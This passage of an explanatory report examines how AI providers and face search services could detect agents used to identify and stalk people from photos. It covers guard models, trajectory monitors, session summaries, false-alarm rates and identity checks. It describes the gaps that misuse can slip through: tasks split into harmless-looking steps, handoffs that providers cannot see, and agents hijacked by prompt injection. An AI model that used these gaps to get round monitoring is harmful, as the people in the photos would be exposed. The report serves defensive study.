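| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face in the input | Yes | Usually, unless the operator's software handles the photo by itself | No | No |
| Upload to a known address | Yes, directly or in screenshots | No, because the operator's server sends the photo | No | No |
| Tool name and description | Often only a general browser | Yes, in the operator's words | No | No |
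| Results page | Yes | Only what the tool returns | Only if the user pastes it | No |
| Name that appears after the match | Yes | Yes, if the tool or a later page returns one | No, the name comes first | No |
| Search for address or relatives | Yes | Yes, if the model does it | Yes | No |
| Many faces in one account | Yes | Yes, but the account may serve many people | Many names, without faces | No |

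When an operator connects the search tool, the provider may see one business account for thousands of users. A dating-safety app, for example, would search for many faces even if each user searched for only one. The provider can't tell whether the searches come from one heavy user or many light ones unless the operator passes on an identifier for each user. The operator knows which tool it has connected and who is using it, so it can better look for abuse.

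In a user handoff, the traffic looks like ordinary research on a person. The provider has one weak clue if the agent has just declined to identify someone in a photo and the user then supplies a name from the same account. The provider can connect the two events only if it keeps a record of the refusal. Even then, the user may have remembered an old friend's name.

If an agent runs on a local model, the model's provider can't see what the agent does. The face search service and the websites the agent visits still receive its traffic, so any detection has to come from them.

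### Lists of addresses and checks on single steps

The simplest method is for the provider to compare the address of each page the agent tries to open with a list of face search addresses. This is fast and takes little computing power.

Such a list can show that someone visited a site, but not why. Liberty Investigates' *Met police computers access ‘dangerous’ facial recognition search engine* reported that London's Metropolitan Police computers had accessed PimEyes, and that the force had blocked the site on its network. A critic of the force welcomed the block but wanted to know how often officers had used PimEyes, what for, and who was affected. New Zealand's police had counted their visits but couldn't say what they were for either.

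A provider can also have software judge each tool call before it runs. This software is often a guard model, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes as an auxiliary model that assesses another model's inputs or outputs without changing that model. A guard model could stop an upload to a face search service that is too new to be on any list, if the call or the page shows what the service does.

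The check has to be quick, because the agent waits for it at every step. *ToolSafe* (2026) notes that some agent monitors reason for too long to be practical for checking individual calls. A smaller model is faster but makes mistakes. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026), built on a small model, correctly judged 84.8% of single steps and 83.0% of whole trajectories. Guards made for text moderation generally struggled on the same kind of test, particularly when the judgement depended on how an agent used its tools.

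Accuracy on a benchmark combines missed abuse and false alarms in one number, so a provider can't tell from it how many innocent users the guard would interrupt. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls (an invented rate) and its errors are independent, a harmless task with 20 calls has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

Splitting a task into smaller requests weakens any check that looks at one step at a time.

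### Monitors that read the whole trajectory

A trajectory monitor analyzes the user's request, the agent's actions and the results together. It can connect a photo at the start with an address search twenty steps later, even if neither looks alarming on its own.

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on agents that controlled a computer. They wrote 104 harmful tasks, half of which required the agent to operate the computer, for example to disable a firewall or steal passwords. Nine language models acted as the agent, and four acted as monitors. A task counted as detected if a monitor labeled it malicious at any step.

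The monitors typically caught 65% to 85% of the harmful computer tasks and averaged 77%. They did better on ordinary harmful prompts, such as a request for fake news, where a single answer contains most of the evidence. In one computer task, the agent copied someone's pictures into an upload folder so they could be stolen later. A monitor that read only the commands classified this as harmless, but it detected the theft when it could also read the instruction and the agent's reasoning.

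That comparison slightly overstates the monitor's ability, because the instruction was explicit that the transfer was stealthy and unauthorised. The man on the train wouldn't write that. The detection rate also counts only malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged every task would score 100%. None of the seven categories of computer task is about identifying a person. Current models may well make better monitors than the ones Tian and colleagues used, but judging them would still require a false alarm rate as well as a detection rate.

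*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts. In 582 of them, a user pursues a harmful goal through three to thirteen harmless-looking requests. Another 583 are harmless conversations included for comparison. The paper tests 17 monitor set-ups, each allowed to raise false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

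They also checked whether the alarm was timely, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment the agent carried out the overall goal. The table gives the results for four set-ups that used the same model, Gemma 4.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks caught | First alarm on time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message | The action in that message | 78% | 33% |
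| The whole conversation so far | The intent behind all the requests | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that another step extracts from the conversation | Those passages | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation raised the catch rate from 78% to about 95%. Timing was poor for every set-up. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often when the agent was taking a harmless preparatory step. The timing scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the alarm threshold using the same conversations they scored. When they set it on separate conversations, Gemma's scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

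For face search, an alarm that is timely by this study's definition could still come too late. If the overall goal is to find the woman's address, an alarm counts as timely until the agent has found it. The agent uploads her photo much earlier, though, and an alarm after the upload can prevent only the profile. An alarm when the man attaches the photo would protect her best, but it would also interrupt everyone who wants help cropping a portrait.

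Pramod and colleagues also tested the monitors on versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most of the models they tried, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. A provider that counted alarms against an account would therefore punish some users for requests that its agent had refused.

A major limitation of these results is that one language model wrote every agent message and simulated every tool result, and other models labelled where the harm in the split tasks began. Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores suggest a monitor will catch unintentional breaches of policy but don't show that it can withstand someone deliberately trying to defeat it.

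Lermen and colleagues, whose agents identified people from their forum posts, doubt that providers can detect such work, because each step of their system looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Their doubt applies well to the user handoff but less well to the agent upload, because sending a face to PimEyes isn't an ordinary summarising task and the destination is recognisable. Pramod's results also look more hopeful partly because all the pieces of each task were in one conversation, and a monitor can only connect pieces that the provider has kept together.

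Because the provider runs the model, it can also examine the model's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes while it works. *Agent Safety From Within* proposes a monitor that scores a trajectory from these states rather than from another model's written verdict. Such a monitor might respond to what the agent is doing even if the tool's name doesn't reveal it, but it would need testing on face search before anyone could rely on it.

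### Summaries across sessions and account review

Some patterns become visible only over weeks. When Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024, its staff worried about tasks that are harmless one at a time. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which uses fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A classifier that scores each interaction separately has no good way to tell these apart.

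*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's solution. A language model first condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted and what happened in the outside world. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to typical interactions.

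The harm rating determines which reports people review. A reviewer reads the report and, if it looks like a violation, opens the interactions it cites and a random sample of the others. The random sample is a good precaution because a language model that has misinterpreted an account could select only the interactions that support its mistake. If the reviewer confirms a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

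Anthropic's staff compared individual summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding about harm. Both figures include summaries graded "mostly" accurate or complete, which could have minor flaws. Sumers and colleagues also say that they tested the harm ratings against human judgement using standard methods, but they don't report how often the ratings caught harm or raised false alarms. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst real misuse they had found was a small amount of advertising spam.

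Tian and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence. They applied the same two-stage method to their harmful computer tasks and improved detection by up to 13%, with larger gains when a stronger model did the monitoring. They tested the method only within single tasks, so their results don't measure how well it finds patterns across a user's sessions.

The method suits face search because its main advantage is the seventh signal, but a summary can leave out the one detail that matters. For example, "The user researched a woman's career and home town" would accurately describe a session that began with a secret photo. A provider would have to tell the summariser to record whether a face search took place and whether the user already knew the person's name. Anthropic's monitor did flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives even though its instructions hadn't mentioned such attempts,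 but they are much more obviously dangerous than looking up a stranger.

The number of photos an account uploads doesn't show how many people are in them. Thirty uploads could be of thirty women, or of one woman who is looking for copies of thirty pictures of herself. To tell these cases apart without creating face templates, a provider could count the different names that follow the searches, or have a reviewer look at the photos in the few accounts that other signals have already flagged.

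### False alarms when abuse is rare

Even if a monitor catches almost every abuser, nearly all of its alarms can be false. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose an AI company's agents run 10 million sessions, and 100 of them are abusive face searches. If a monitor flags 99% of the abusive sessions and only 0.1% of the others, it will flag 99 abusive sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in a hundred will be correct.

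The same thing happens to face search results when few of the people searched for are in the index. The table shows how much a lower false alarm rate helps.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | about 1,000,000 | 99 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |

The false alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of abuse for even half the alarms to be right. In this example, that means one false alarm per 100,000 innocent sessions. The 10% false alarm rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a company with that rate would have to review a million innocent sessions.

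A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 is also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor achieves it, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Pramod's split-task set has 583 harmless conversations, so a monitor that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true rate of 0.5%, or 50,000 false alarms in the example.

The company can do much better by running the monitor only on sessions that visit a known face search service. Suppose only 2,000 of the 10 million sessions do, and these include 90 of the 100 abusive ones. Abuse then makes up 4.5% of the sessions the monitor checks. A much worse monitor, which catches 90% of the abusive sessions it checks and wrongly flags 1% of the others, would produce 81 true alarms and about 19 false ones. It would miss 19 abusive sessions in total, 10 of them because they never visited a known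 service.

An address list and a trajectory monitor are most useful together. The list narrows down what the monitor has to review, and the monitor supplies context that the list lacks. This works only where the provider can see the address, so it can't detect a user handoff. Almost any monitor for handoffs would produce mostly false alarms, because research on named people is so common and so rarely abusive.

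The calculation also assumes that all innocent users are equally likely to be flagged. Among people who visit face search services, false alarms would fall mainly on those whose sessions resemble a stalker's, such as a reporter, a daughter looking for her missing father, or a woman checking several photos of herself. The 1% in the example is therefore optimistic unless the monitor can determine whose face is in the photo.

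### What monitoring costs users

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". That is fair, because a provider has to process many other users' photos and histories to find the few people who misuse face search.

Checking a web address against a list is less intrusive than having a person review a session. The check reveals little beyond what the provider's systems already handled, but a reviewer who opens a flagged session may see a user's intimate photos, a medical appointment in another browser tab, or a message to a lawyer. In the train case, the review also exposes the woman's face, name and address to another stranger.

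Summaries reduce how much a reviewer has to read, but they are sensitive too. Even one as short as "The user searched for explicit photos of herself" would be damaging if it leaked. Anthropic gives the summaries the same access restrictions as the original conversations. Sumers and colleagues also recognise that having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns. However, a provider that reads none of it can't find out what its monitor misses.

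Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their inputs and outputs after answering. The provider can't summarize these customers' activity across sessions, but it can still check each task as it runs. An agent usually sends the history of its task back to the model at each step, as Tian's agents did, so a monitor can read much of that history and stop the task without storing anything. If the contract allows, the provider could also keep a count of each customer's face search uploads to spot unusual volume without storing any photos.

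False accusations are the most serious harm to individuals. In the example with 10,000 false alarms, a company that banned everyone its monitor flagged would ban about a hundred innocent people for each abuser. A woman flagged while trying to get her photos taken down would lose her account, and perhaps her work with it, and might have to show the photos to a stranger to get the account back.

The provider's response should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is. Declining one upload on weak evidence delays an honest user by a few minutes. A ban needs much stronger evidence, human review, and a way to appeal.

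A monitor may also correctly flag an identification that the user never requested, because a prompt injection has hijacked the agent. In tests of such attacks by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation scored 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. One that judged the agent's actions scored 0.985. The second monitor is much better at stopping a hijacked agent, but a reviewer would still have to find out where the instruction came from before blaming the account holder.

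### What face search services and websites can do

A face search service has every photo that a customer submits, the payment details, and a record of how often the customer returns, which the AI company may not have. The service usually doesn't have the conversation in which the user explained what the search was for.

PimEyes has grounds to act on the searches it receives. A 2025 letter from Senator Blackburn's office quotes PimEyes' terms, under which "any search pertaining to other individuals is strictly prohibited". This is stricter than the company's other statements about consent. Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes accused of “surveillance and stalking on a scale previously unimaginable”* reports that PimEyes has a data security unit that looks for suspicious activity, such as a male user who searches only for women. That test might catch a habitual stalker but not someone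 who needs only one search, such as the man on the train.

In October 2023, PimEyes introduced technical measures to block searches for children's faces. It had already deleted 200 accounts over inappropriate searches for minors, according to IAPP's *PimEyes bans children's biometric searches* (2023). The service ran about 118,000 searches a day at the time, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023). Nobody outside the company can tell what share of the misuse those 200 accounts were responsible for.

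Automated and shared use was a problem for PimEyes before AI agents. In *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, an interview with PimEyes' chief executive, netzpolitik.org brought up Telegram bots that offered searches through the service. According to the outlet's research, the main users of at least one bot were men trying to find and stalk women. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes PimEyes subscribers on anonymous forums who routinely offered to search for any photo and pass on the results. Searches from such a subscriber's account would include many unrelated faces, mostly of women and girls, and both PimEyes and an AI provider could look for this kind of pattern.

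PimEyes promises on its home page that photos are "never stored without your permission". This is good for privacy but makes it harder to review an account's past activity. The company could still count searches, or record the apparent age and sex of each face, without keeping the photo.

Smaller services have some of the same means. FaceSearch makes visitors prove they are human before giving them free searches. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), it also stores a scrambled code that lets it recognise a visitor's network without keeping the network's address. Under FaceSearch's *Terms of Service* (2026), clearing cookies or opening another account doesn't give a visitor more free searches. These measures protect the company's revenue rather than the people in the photos, but a service that can count free searches per network could use similar methods to notice automated visits.

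A face search service may not want to detect agents, because it earns money from searches, including those an agent runs through a paying customer's account. Even a service that sells an API, as FaceCheck.ID does, could require developers to say what their product does and could close accounts that break the rules.

The signature that ChatGPT agent attaches to its web requests shows which company's agent is visiting, but presumably not which user sent it. If a face search service reported a suspicious search to OpenAI with the exact time, OpenAI could look for the session and see what the user had asked for. There is no public evidence that AI companies and face search services cooperate like this. If a developer runs the browser for a computer-use agent, the developer would have to add the signature, because the AI company doesn't send the request.

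People-search sites can act later, before the agent gets the address. Some already distinguish between people and programs in their terms. Pipl, which sells information about people, describes one form of its service as "manually operated or otherwise non-automated" and "human-facing". An agent that used it would probably break those terms. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit the rate of requests for user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. These measures would slow someone who wants profiles of a whole crowd, but would hardly affect an agent that looks up one person.

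Unlike the AI provider's checks, the websites' checks also apply to user handoffs and local models. The operator of a people-search site doesn't know that the search began with a face, but can ask any automated visitor to stop.

### Checking who the user is

Identity checks can make abuse riskier and bans more effective, though they don't detect face searches. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* reported that Anthropic was introducing such checks "for a few use cases". Users have to show a government-issued photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie. Another company, Persona, holds the documents. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm users' identities and doesn't train its models on it.

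A stalker who has shown his passport knows that the police could trace a search to him. If the provider checks for repeated identities, he also can't simply open another account after a ban. But a passport check doesn't establish whether he has the right to search for the woman in the photo he uploads. Other users have to identify themselves too, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a woman hiding from a violent husband.

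A check at the face search service could be more effective. Biometric Update quoted an identity specialist named Gunn, who proposed in 2022 that PimEyes verify a customer's photo ID and then use its own technology to limit the search to that person's face. This would enforce the consent rule for people searching for themselves. It would apply equally to human customers and agents, so the AI provider wouldn't have to judge whether the user's story is true.

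PimEyes asks people who want to leave its index for ID, but has rejected identity checks for its customers. The Cook County State's Attorney (2024), the prosecutor's office for Chicago and its suburbs, warned residents that PimEyes's opt-out instructions require a copy of an ID with the name visible, and told them to follow the office's own instructions instead.

An AI provider that has verified an account holder's identity could check whether the name found through an agent's face search is the account holder's, without comparing any faces. If the names match, the user is probably looking for her own photos, and the agent can help her get them removed. If they don't, the agent can stop before it collects anything more about the person. Some women would fail the check because their photos appear online under a former or professional name, and some searches for strangers would pass because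 the stranger shares the user's name. The check also comes too late to prevent the photo from being uploaded to the face search service.
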